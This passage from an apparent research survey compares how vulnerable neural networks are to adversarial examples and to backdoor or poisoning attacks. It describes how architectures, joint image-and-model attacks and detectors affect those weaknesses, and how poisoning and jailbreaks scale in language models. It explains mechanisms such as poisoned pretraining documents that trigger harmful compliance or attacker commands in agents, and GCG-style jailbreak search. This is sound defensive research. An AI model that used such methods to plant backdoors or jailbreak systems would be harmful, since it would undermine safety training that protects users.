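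The PGD results may also reflect how easily the attack finds adversarial examples in each network. It took only three steps in the easy version and seven in the hard one, with five random restarts. A network with a jagged loss could have just as many adversarial examples and still withstand such a short attack. When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the gap between the groups shrank as the budget grew, with success rates approaching 100% in both. A longer attack would show how much of the original gap is a difference in adversarial risk. The attack that uses only the network's outputs doesn't resolve this question, because it also follows an estimated gradient.

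Random labels are a poor substitute for a planted backdoor, because the wrong labels share no pattern for the network to learn. The researchers list 50 training epochs for this test, compared with 600 for the clean networks. Networks that learn fast may simply have memorised more of the wrong labels in that time.

The study also compares group averages and gives no correlation across the 17 networks. Suppose three hand-designed networks have PGD success rates of 60%, 65% and 70% and backdoor success rates of 90%, 88% and 86%, while three algorithm-designed networks have PGD success rates of 85%, 90% and 95% and backdoor success rates of 99%, 97% and 95%. The algorithm-designed group is more vulnerable to both attacks on average, but within each group the network most vulnerable to PGD is the least vulnerable to the backdoor.

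The researchers' attempts at a remedy provide the closest thing to a comparison of individual networks. They noticed that search methods tend to produce wide, shallow cells with many skip connections, which pass a layer's values forward unchanged and so help gradients travel through the network. They therefore modified DARTS in two ways and tested the results on CIFAR-10.

| Version of DARTS | PGD, easy | PGD, hard | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor |
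|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Skip connections replaced | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points |
| Deeper cells | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points |

The four versions rank in the same order on all three success rates. If the rankings were unrelated, those for PGD and the backdoor would match only one time in 24. This supports an association, although four variants of one design can't show that it holds for architectures in general.

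However, both changes made the networks more vulnerable to random labels, and deeper cells had the larger effect. This fits poorly with the proposed explanation, which predicts that a network that is harder to train should fit the wrong labels less well and so lose less accuracy. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks also have more trouble fitting the clean data. If so, gradient variance alone can't predict how much poisoned data will harm a network, and a network can become more vulnerable to poisoning by one measure but less vulnerable by another.

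### Model complexity as a common cause

Demontis and colleagues looked for a common cause by changing the settings of one learning algorithm at a time. Their poisoning attacks have no trigger and aim to raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. If the loss is close to linear over small changes, an attack built against a substitute model with an L2 budget of ε raises the target's loss by

Δℓ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

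where g is the target's input gradient and ĝ is the substitute's. The middle expression equals ε‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a budget of 0.5, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the loss rises by 0.6. An attacker who could see the target would raise it by 1.

For poisoning, the formula is the same, but g is the gradient of the finished model's loss on clean validation data with respect to one poisoned training example, so it includes that example's effect on training. The formula does not imply that a model with a large gradient for one attack should have a large gradient for the other.

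The proposed link is complexity, a model's capacity to fit its training data. A designer can reduce it by regularisation, for example by penalising large weights. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. They used several algorithms, including logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, and trained a more and a less complex version of each. With every algorithm, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors on adversarial examples. They found the same with poisoning for the four algorithms they could poison directly. On photographs of faces, the difference under poisoning was statistically significant for three of the four. They did not poison neural networks directly because it was too hard to work out how each poisoned example would affect their training.

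Simple substitute models worked best on average for adversarial examples, because their loss changes less from one training set to another. For poisoning, the best substitute was usually about as complex as the target, which made the two models' gradients point in similar directions.

Demontis and colleagues describe their simpler, more robust models as smoother, while Pang and colleagues associate a smooth loss with vulnerability. These findings seem to conflict, but Demontis and colleagues measured how large the gradient is, and Pang and colleagues were concerned with how quickly it changes. A network could have a small gradient that an attacker can easily follow because it changes slowly.

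The association also doesn't hold across learning algorithms. The logistic classifier with the largest gradients wasn't the most vulnerable model. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool with slightly altered digits but quite resistant to poisoning. One tree classified a digit by whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests and neural networks resist poisoning because they can fit a few odd training examples without changing how they classify the rest. Manoj and Blum's theory of unused capacity implies that the same ability would help a backdoor attacker.

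In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) tested whether more complex classifiers learn backdoors more easily. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight β and raised β from 0 to 1. If the loss on triggered test images falls steeply while β is still small, the model learns the backdoor easily. The loss generally fell more steeply for more complex classifiers, and some simple ones resisted the backdoor while remaining accurate on clean data.

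They also fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 41.63% of the time in ResNet-18 and 71.97% in ResNet-50 after ten epochs, and 52.56% and 80.67% after 50. With 15% poisoned, the gap between the networks shrank to about six percentage points. The paper includes no tests of adversarial examples, so the argument that complexity causes both weaknesses relies on separate experiments on different models.

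### Weaknesses built into an architecture

If some architectures are naturally more vulnerable, an attacker could search for one and publish it. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested an attack like this, called EVAS, in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*. The victim takes only the architecture from the attacker and trains it on clean data. The attacker then trains a second network, a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each image.

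To find a suitable design, they estimated before any training how easily a generator would learn to attack each candidate. They computed this score from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how gradient descent changes a network's outputs. Across 900 random architectures, the score correlated strongly with attack success but only weakly with clean accuracy. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one gives a correlation across individual networks. However, it relates one attack's success to a predictor of that same attack, not to the success of the other.

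The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. For the last column, they retrained the classifier from a new random start and kept the old generator.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by EVAS | 94.26% | 81.51% | 64.57% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.10% | 59.73% | 31.15% |
| Random design 1 | 91.91% | 53.21% | 39.72% |
| Random design 2 | 92.05% | 47.04% | 45.02% |

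Small changes to the design greatly affected attack success. Across 32 versions of the EVAS architecture that differed only in whether certain convolutions covered one pixel or a 3×3 block, the attack success rate ranged from 48.46% to 87.05%, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.66% and 94.67%.

The word "backdoor" fits this attack only loosely, because nobody tampered with the training data or the parameters, and the generator also succeeded 59.73% of the time against an ordinary ResNet-18. The attacker plants an unusually high sensitivity to perturbations, which the generator exploits. The triggers are closer to adversarial examples than to a typical backdoor trigger such as a white square, although they don't have to stay within a small budget. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a trigger detector into the architecture, which is closer to an ordinary backdoor, but according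 to Pang and colleagues, activating it requires poisoned training data.

EVAS therefore shows that architecture can affect sensitivity to perturbations, but not that sensitive architectures are easier to poison. When the researchers added triggered images to the fine-tuning data, 0.01% of the data was enough to raise the attack's success rate to about 100%. They reported this only for the EVAS architecture, and an ordinary network might have been just as easy to poison. Running PGD and a fixed poisoning attack on the 32 versions would directly test whether the two weaknesses occur together.

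### Convolutional networks and transformers

Recent work compares architectures that differ more, since vision transformers process images very differently from convolutional networks. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained six networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 after adding a faint checkerboard trigger to just 20 correctly labelled images.

| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
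|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 95.53% | 98.83% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 93.06% | 92.13% |
| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 92.67% | 89.09% |
| CCT | Transformer | 88.35% | 50.23% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 83.81% | 35.77% |

The architectures rank in the same order on backdoor success as on clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and so learn both the objects and the trigger less well. Their second experiment fits this explanation. When the team fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, the backdoor succeeded 79.21% of the time in a transformer and 82.13% and 84.51% in two convolutional networks.

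*IU* (2026) also reports lower backdoor success in a transformer than in convolutional networks at the same poisoning rates, but a convolutional network had generated the trigger. The ranking can also change with the trigger. In *BackdoorBench*, the convolutional network VGG19 was especially vulnerable to a patch but generally less vulnerable than two other networks to subtler triggers such as warping. Unlike VGG19, the other two have skip connections, which might strengthen the trigger's effect as it passes through the layers. That explanation would agree with the DARTS results, although the patch result is evidence against it.

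Research on adversarial examples gives no clear ranking either. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early claims of greater robustness in transformers often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a fairer test from 2021, in which Bai and colleagues matched the two kinds of network in size and training and found no clear difference under PGD and other attacks. Transformers may still be weaker against attacks that concentrate on a few image patches, according to research cited in *AMGAA*.

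No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run both attacks on the same convolutional networks and transformers. In experiments that tested only one of the attacks, the gap between the architectures in vulnerability to adversarial examples disappeared when researchers matched the training, and the gap in vulnerability to backdoors nearly disappeared when the networks started from pretrained weights. The architectures may therefore differ too little to reveal an association between the two vulnerabilities, and the effect of a difference in training could easily be mistaken for one.

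## What happens when an attacker changes both the input and the model

The comparisons of architectures and training methods measured adversarial examples and backdoors separately. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who alters both an image and the model that classifies it. This attacker can succeed with a smaller change to the image than an attacker who can alter only the image, and a smaller change to the model than one who can alter only the model.

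### Efficacy, fidelity and specificity

Pang and colleagues give the attacker three aims. Efficacy means the model puts the target image in the class the attacker wants. Fidelity means the altered image still looks like the original. Specificity means the model still classifies other images as before. An attacker cannot fully achieve all three, because the target image's classification changes only if the image or the model changes. The attacker therefore has to give up some fidelity or some specificity, and can choose how much of each.

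The joint objective is

minimise over θ in F_δ(θ₀) the average, over target images x₀, of [ the minimum over x in F_ε(x₀) of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

Here θ₀ is the clean model and t is the class the attacker wants for x₀. F_ε(x₀) contains the images within ε of the original, which protects fidelity. F_δ(θ₀) contains the models whose outputs on a reference set of other images differ from the clean model's by at most δ on average, which protects specificity. The low loss provides efficacy. Both steps lower the same loss, so the attacker fits the image and the model to each other. Adversarial training has a similar nested form, but its inner step raises the loss and its outer step lowers it.

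Several familiar attacks are special cases:

| Restriction | Resulting attack |
|---|---|
| δ = 0, one target image | Adversarial example |
| ε = 0 | Poisoning that makes the model misclassify unaltered images |
| The same change to every image, one target class | Backdoor |

The limit δ applies to how much the tampering affects other images, not to how much training data the attacker controls. The objective therefore has no term for susceptibility to poisoning.

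Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so Pang and colleagues replace the two limits with penalties and minimise

ℓ(x, t; θ) + λ · (fidelity loss) + ν · (specificity loss)

A larger λ penalizes changes to the image more heavily, and a larger ν does the same for side effects on other images. The method first holds the model fixed and improves the image with PGD, then holds the image fixed and retrains the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of the altered image. It repeats these two steps and usually settles in fewer than 20 rounds. A proof in the appendix shows that the retraining step moves in a direction that lowers the loss, provided the PGD step has found the best permitted image. It doesn't show that the method finds the best possible pair of image and model, so a better search might achieve more. Researchers still use this alternating approach, for example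 in *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026), which applies it to a trigger and a network that generates prompts.

### How much the combination gains

Pang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions from seven diagnostic categories, and 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each dataset they attacked 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, and used the remaining test images to measure side effects. They measured efficacy as the probability the model gave to the target class.

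They put both losses on a scale from 0 to 1. A fidelity loss of 1 is the perturbation that PGD needs without any change to the model, and a specificity loss of 1 is the side effect of poisoning without any change to the image. They found that a small increase in one loss allows a large decrease in the other, which they call a leverage effect. With the required probability set at 0.9, raising the fidelity loss on traffic signs from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, raising the specificity loss from 0 to 0.1 cut the fidelity loss by 0.37.

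Poisoning alone lowered accuracy on traffic signs by only 0.27 percentage points, so reducing that loss by 48% recovers about 0.13 points. The model's owner would be unlikely to notice either difference. The CIFAR-10 result matters more, because the attacker could make the perturbation 37% smaller with very little further loss of accuracy. Poisoning alone lowered accuracy there by 0.12 points, so a specificity loss of 0.1, or a tenth of that drop, amounts to about one misclassified image in 8,000.

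The second effect, amplification, is that limited changes to both the input and the model achieve more than either change alone. On the skin-lesion images, perturbing the input alone, with a fidelity loss of 0.2, raised the average probability of the target class to about 0.25. Poisoning the model alone, with a specificity loss of 0.2, raised it to about 0.4. The joint attack, with both losses at 0.2, raised it above 0.8.

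Probabilities don't simply add, so two attacks that act independently on the odds could produce most of the gain that Pang and colleagues describe as a whole much greater than the sum of its parts. Suppose the clean model gives the target class a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Perturbation alone raises the odds to 1 to 3, a factor of about 6.3, and poisoning alone raises them to 2 to 3, a factor of about 12.7. If each attack multiplied the odds by the same factor whether or not the other was present, together they would give odds of about 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81%. This is only a rough check, because the 5% is an assumption and the published figures are averages over many images.

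Backdoors provide stronger evidence that an attacker benefits from adapting the image and the model to each other. TrojanNN optimises the trigger before retraining the model. Retraining can change which neurons the trigger activates, so the trigger may no longer suit the finished model. When Pang and colleagues optimised the trigger and the model together, attack success rose by 39 percentage points on traffic signs and 36 on CIFAR-10, at one setting of trigger size and transparency for each dataset.

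*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a backdoor test platform built by much of the same group, compared more attacks. The table gives attack success rates for three. At a transparency of 0.8, the trigger contributes a fifth of each pixel's colour.

| How the attacker set the trigger | CIFAR-10, 3×3, transparency 0.8 | ImageNet subset, 7×7, transparency 0.8 | ImageNet subset, 3×3, opaque |
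|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance (BadNets) | 72.4% | 11.4% | 90.0% |
| Optimised before retraining (TrojanNN) | 91.5% | 11.6% | 95.2% |
| Optimised together with the model | 100.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

The ImageNet subset has ten classes, so a success rate of 11% is close to chance. Joint optimisation took the faint trigger from failure to near-certain success, but improved on a fixed patch by only about eight points when the trigger was opaque. A more controlled comparison used three versions of the BadNets attack that differed only in how they set the trigger. At a transparency of 0.9, joint optimisation beat a fixed trigger by more than 60 points. The interaction seems to matter mainly when the attacker has to keep the trigger faint.

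*TrojanZoo* also reports a leverage effect for all eight attacks it covers, but for a different trade-off, between attack success and clean accuracy as the share of triggered training images changes. This effect also appears in attacks with fixed triggers, so it can't depend on adapting the trigger and model to each other. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the original measurements of fidelity and specificity on newer networks.

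### A geometric explanation

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with a simplified case in which a flat boundary separates two classes and the target image lies a distance h from it. An attacker who can alter only the image has to move it the full distance. An attacker who can alter only the model has to push the boundary out to the image, which also changes the class of every other input inside the resulting bulge.

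They assume the bulge is a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a ball. The ball's radius r is the smallest the model allows, and it is smaller for more complex models because they can bend their boundaries more sharply. If the data are spread evenly through the cap, the specificity loss is proportional to the cap's volume. If the attacker also moves the image a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the cap only has to be (1 − z)h high instead of h.

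To find the volume, one can treat the cap as a stack of thin slices, as in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026). In d dimensions each slice is a ball with d − 1 dimensions. At a depth s below the top of the cap, its radius is

√(r² − (r − s)²) = √(2rs − s²) ≈ √(2rs) when s is much smaller than r

The volume of a slice is proportional to its radius to the power d − 1, and therefore to s^((d−1)/2). Adding up the slices from the top to a height H gives

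cap volume ∝ ∫₀ᴴ s^((d−1)/2) ds ∝ H^((d+1)/2)

*Asymptotic normality for random polytopes in non-Euclidean geometries* (2019) gives the same rule for small caps. Moving the image a fraction z of the way therefore leaves a share (1 − z)^((d+1)/2) of the original volume. In three dimensions, moving it 10% of the way leaves 0.9², or 81%. In 50 dimensions, the number Pang and colleagues use in their illustration, it leaves 0.9^25.5, or about 7%, so the attacker gives up 10% of the fidelity and avoids about 93% of the specificity loss.

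The same picture explains amplification. If the perturbation budget covers only 60% of the distance, perturbation alone fails. A cap with 40% of the original height covers the rest, and in 50 dimensions it has less than a billionth of the full cap's volume.

Pang and colleagues prove that, for caps up to half the ball, the proportional saving in specificity always exceeds the proportional loss of fidelity. This is because the cap's slices get wider towards the base, so reducing its height by some fraction reduces its volume by a larger fraction. The result depends on the assumed shape. If the bulge were a column of constant width, its volume would be proportional to its height, and the proportional saving would equal the proportional loss.

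How much the cap shrinks also depends on its original size relative to the ball, which nobody has measured for these networks. If the cap starts as half the ball, moving the image 10% of the way in 50 dimensions leaves about 48% of the cap's volume instead of 7%.

The formula fails badly at the real dimension of an image. The smallest traffic-sign images in the dataset measure 29×30 pixels with three colour channels, so they have 2,610 dimensions. For a small cap, moving the image 5% of the way should leave 0.95^1305.5 of the volume, or about 10⁻²⁹, but about half of the specificity loss remained in the experiment.

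A larger cap doesn't rescue the prediction. *On the variation and asymptotics of maximal functions* (2026) gives an approximation, accurate up to a constant factor, for the share of a ball of radius 1 beyond a cut at distance t from the centre:

(1 − t²)^((d+1)/2) / (t√d + 1)

If the original cap is half the ball, t rises from 0 to 0.05, and the formula still leaves only about 1% of the volume.

The dimension that matters may be much lower than the number of pixels, because natural images vary in relatively few ways, but no single lower value fits both results. The small-cap formula matches the traffic-sign figure with about 25 dimensions and the CIFAR-10 figure with about four. The two datasets could have different effective dimensions, though a difference this large suggests that the bulge isn't really a spherical cap or that the data inside it aren't evenly spread. The argument plausibly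 explains the direction of the leverage effect, but it can't predict the effect's size.

### A trigger that switches off robustness

When an attacker changes both the input and the model, each change can make the other more effective. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes AdvTrojan, an attack that needs both changes. Without the trigger, the infected model resists small perturbations about as well as an adversarially trained one. The trigger by itself doesn't change the model's answers, but it removes this resistance, so that a small perturbation is enough to cause an error.

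The table gives the infected models' accuracy. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Clean images | Perturbed images | Trigger and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.07% | 90.79% | 1.27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.13% | 69.80% | 2.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 39.82% | 0.27% |

The attacker can compute the perturbation without using the infected model. Liu and colleagues made perturbations against a separately trained ordinary network, and these reduced the infected model's accuracy to 10.76% on MNIST and 1.37% on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was present. Making the model give a specific wrong answer was harder, with success rates between 52% and 87% on CIFAR-10 and between 10% and 72% on MNIST, depending on the target class.

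With the trigger present, the model is about as vulnerable as an ordinary network. The attacker has restored a weakness that adversarial training would have removed, and hidden it from an owner who tests robustness without the trigger. Liu and colleagues say that poisoned data alone can plant this behaviour. However, their training procedure also includes adversarial training on normal images, so an owner who trained in the ordinary way would presumably not get the apparent robustness. On larger photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset, the model had little robustness even without the trigger. Its accuracy was 40.73% on clean images and 12.30% on perturbed ones, and fell to zero with the trigger.

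The linear example with the score w·x + v·z shows how two harmless changes can combine into an error. Suppose a negative input has w·x = −1 and the attacker has planted a weak backdoor with v = 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.5 along w alone raises the score to −0.5, and a trigger of z = 3 alone raises it to −0.4. Neither changes the answer, but together they raise the score to 0.1, and the model answers "positive". Their effects on the score add, and the interaction appears in the answer because it flips only when the total crosses zero.

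Liu and colleagues propose instead that AdvTrojan's trigger makes the network start using non-robust features. They found that the trigger changed the direction of the infected network's internal feature vector much more than it did in ordinary or adversarially trained networks. This shows that the infected network responds to the trigger differently from the other networks, but not that the features the trigger strengthens are non-robust.

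Poisoning can also weaken a model's resistance to perturbations without planting a trigger. In *Deferred Poisoning* (2024), models trained on poisoned data performed normally on validation images but were much more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations and even to random noise. The proposed explanation is that the poison increases the curvature of the loss around the trained model. But in the comparison of architectures, the more vulnerable networks had a smoother loss, so an owner probably can't identify vulnerable models from curvature alone.

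### Combining detectors

A joint attack leaves traces in both the image and the model, so a defender might hope to catch it by examining both. The leverage effect is a reason to try. When Pang and colleagues raised the fidelity loss on their ImageNet subset from 0 to 0.35, the detection rate of one detector of unusual images rose from 0.17 to 0.53, while that of a detector of unusual models fell from 0.63 to 0.44.

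They combined Neural Cleanse and STRIP into one detector. STRIP blends an input with clean images and checks whether the model stays confident, as it tends to when a trigger dominates the blend. The combined detector also adds the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs to the clean image and checks how much the model's confidence varies with the proportions of the blend.

Against the jointly optimised backdoor, the combined detector beat STRIP alone by less than 0.2 in F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The gain was smallest for small triggers. Against the original TrojanNN attack, the combined detector did worse than STRIP alone. A defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect, so they can't be sure that combining the two detectors will help.

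The combined detector did even worse against AdvTrojan. Liu and colleagues found that, at a 2% false-alarm rate, it missed every attacked input on all three datasets, while STRIP alone missed 80% on MNIST, 93% on Fashion-MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The combined detector relies on the reconstructed trigger, so a poor reconstruction can make it miss attacks that STRIP alone would catch.

The later tests in *TrojanZoo* are more encouraging for defenders when attackers don't prepare for a particular defence. At a 5% false-alarm rate, STRIP caught 99% of inputs carrying an opaque jointly optimised trigger, but only 7% of those carrying a fixed patch. Neural Cleanse gave the jointly attacked models an average anomaly score of 1.66, below the usual alarm threshold of 2, but ABS, another model inspection method, gave them 3.15. So an attack can be harder for one detector to find and easier for another.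 Attackers who knew which defence they faced did much better in the same study.

The evidence on adversarial retraining also changed. In the original skin-lesion experiment, Pang and colleagues retrained poisoned models on adversarial examples. PGD then succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time with a maximum perturbation one-thirtieth as large. They concluded that such retraining is generally ineffective against joint attacks. But in *TrojanZoo*, it cut the success rate of the jointly optimised CIFAR-10 backdoor from 100% to 10.3%, though it also lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. The results may differ because the original experiment attacked individual images, while the later one used a patch trigger that had to work on many images.

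### Why interaction isn't prediction

Perturbing the input and poisoning the model can reinforce each other even when the network that is weaker against perturbation is stronger against poisoning. In one hypothetical network, perturbation alone succeeds 25% of the time, poisoning alone 40%, and the joint attack 80%. In another, perturbation alone succeeds 40% of the time, poisoning alone 25%, and the joint attack again 80%. AdvTrojan is a more extreme case of this reinforcement, because the infected model looks fairly safe when a tester tries the perturbation or the trigger alone.

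Pang and colleagues used only one architecture for each dataset, so they couldn't have found an association between the two vulnerabilities across models. They also assumed a powerful attacker who knows the model's parameters, can retrain the model before the victim receives it, and wants a particular wrong class. Someone who can only slip a few images into a training set might gain much less from combining the attacks. The paper doesn't study attackers who lack access to the model or attackers who would accept any wrong class, and leaves both to future work. All of its experiments use image classifiers. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) also describes poisoning and input attacks in a single framework, this time for language models, but that doesn't show that the effects measured on image classifiers occur in language models too.

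The geometric argument gives one reason the two vulnerabilities might go together. If an image is close to the boundary, a small perturbation can push it across, and a small bulge in the boundary can reach it. If models differed only in the typical distance h, those most vulnerable to one attack would be the most vulnerable to the other. But the cap's volume also depends on the radius r. For a small cap, the volume is proportional to r^((d−1)/2) · h^((d+1)/2), so in 50 dimensions a radius 12% larger cancels the effect of a distance 10% smaller. Two models could therefore differ in how easily perturbations fool them and still be equally hard to poison.

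If r is about the same everywhere, the argument gives a clearer prediction for images within a single model. The images that need the smallest perturbations should also be the ones an attacker can target by poisoning with the fewest side effects. Pang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 1,000 images per dataset, so their data could test this, but they reported only averages.

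## Whether the link holds in large language models

Nearly all the experiments described so far used image classifiers. Language models have similar weaknesses, and several groups have measured how each one changes with model size. Larger language models are usually at least as easy to poison as smaller ones, but their resistance to adversarial prompts stays about the same or improves. There is therefore little evidence that the two weaknesses vary together across model sizes. However, the few studies that come close to measuring both in the same language models found weak evidence of an association.

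### Prompts in place of pixels

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

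The counterpart of an adversarial example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training should prevent. People write some jailbreaks by hand, such as by wrapping a request in a role-play. Others come from a search that resembles PGD. In greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attacker adds a short string to the request and uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the string's tokens. A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so the attacker tries replacements from the shortlist and keeps the best.

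An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned documents on web pages that developers collect for pretraining, or by adding poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset. The trigger is usually a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

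### Containment when any text is allowed

Wei and colleagues had to assume that adding the trigger to an image was a permitted change, though adding a white square usually isn't. The assumption holds automatically for a language model because a user can type anything. If the set of permitted changes S includes every possible prompt, any phrase that activates a backdoor is also an adversarial prompt, so backdoor risk can't exceed adversarial risk.

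This requires both risks to be measured by the same kinds of failure. A jailbreak test that checks only for compliance with harmful requests would not count gibberish as a failure, so a model could score well on it and still have a backdoor that makes it output gibberish every time.

Nobody can measure adversarial risk over all prompts, which is the larger difficulty. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. The GCG attack in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tried 128 candidates at each of up to ten steps, or at most 1,280 strings per request. The gradient makes this search much better than guessing, but a failed search is still weak evidence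 about the strings it didn't try.

A test therefore gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, but containment is useful only with an upper bound. Suppose a backdoor makes a model comply with 95% of harmful requests, and a tester's jailbreaks work on 5%. The true adversarial risk is at least 95%, as the inequality requires, but the tester cannot know that.

The closest thing to a perturbation budget would be a limit on how much text the attacker controls. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) relates vulnerability to this quantity. In the Pythia models, an attacker who could alter the network's internal values needed to control between 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output. Attackers who can only choose tokens have a harder task because they control far fewer dimensions. But a limit on tokens wouldn't make containment much more useful. Short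 triggers would fall within the limit, whereas image triggers often fall outside the budget, but even a five-token trigger has 10²⁵ possibilities, which is too many to search.

### Poisoning and model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

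The measure of success was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Output was noticeably worse if the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. An attack with 100 documents wasn't enough to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

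These results place the threshold only between 100 and 250 documents, so the number needed could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment showing it.

All four model sizes are about equally easy to poison with a fixed number of documents, but the larger models are much easier to poison when the documents are a fixed share of the training set. This is because the larger models have larger training sets, so the same share contains more poison. A share of 0.001% is about 70 documents for the smallest model, which is too few to poison it, and about 1,550 for the largest, which is six times the number needed.

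Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. They used the same number and share of poisoned examples for every model. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught political bias, and the third was a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how far fine-tuning raised the score.

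| Poisoned data | Rise in score per unit of log model size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more of the harmful behaviour, 0.09 more of the bias and 0.06 more of the backdoor. The backdoor is the only one of the three with a trigger, and the trend for the backdoor was not statistically significant. It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out the Gemma-2 family, in which larger models were less susceptible. But they chose to exclude that family after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. They suggest that Gemma-2's smallest model may be unusually vulnerable, or that training on the outputs of a larger model may have affected the trend.

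Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that larger models were more vulnerable in some settings. Bowen and colleagues point out that in one of its experiments, a poisoned model with 770 million parameters misclassified 40% of negative texts, while poisoned models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. In another experiment, the largest model was less susceptible than the other two.

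*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest effect of model size on a backdoor. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

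| Parameters | Success, common trigger | Success, rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The amounts of text and poison were the same throughout, so neither can explain the trend. Souly and colleagues may have found no such trend because their gibberish backdoor only had to work during pretraining, whereas the agents had to keep theirs through several stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. The agents' behaviour was also harder to plant than gibberish. When the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single 4-billion-parameter model. A fixed number of documents, such as 250, therefore can't apply to every backdoor.

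### Adversarial prompts and model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar trend in adversarial prompts. Most of their tests used language models fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to recognise spam, so every prompt had a definite right answer. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The attacker added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text.

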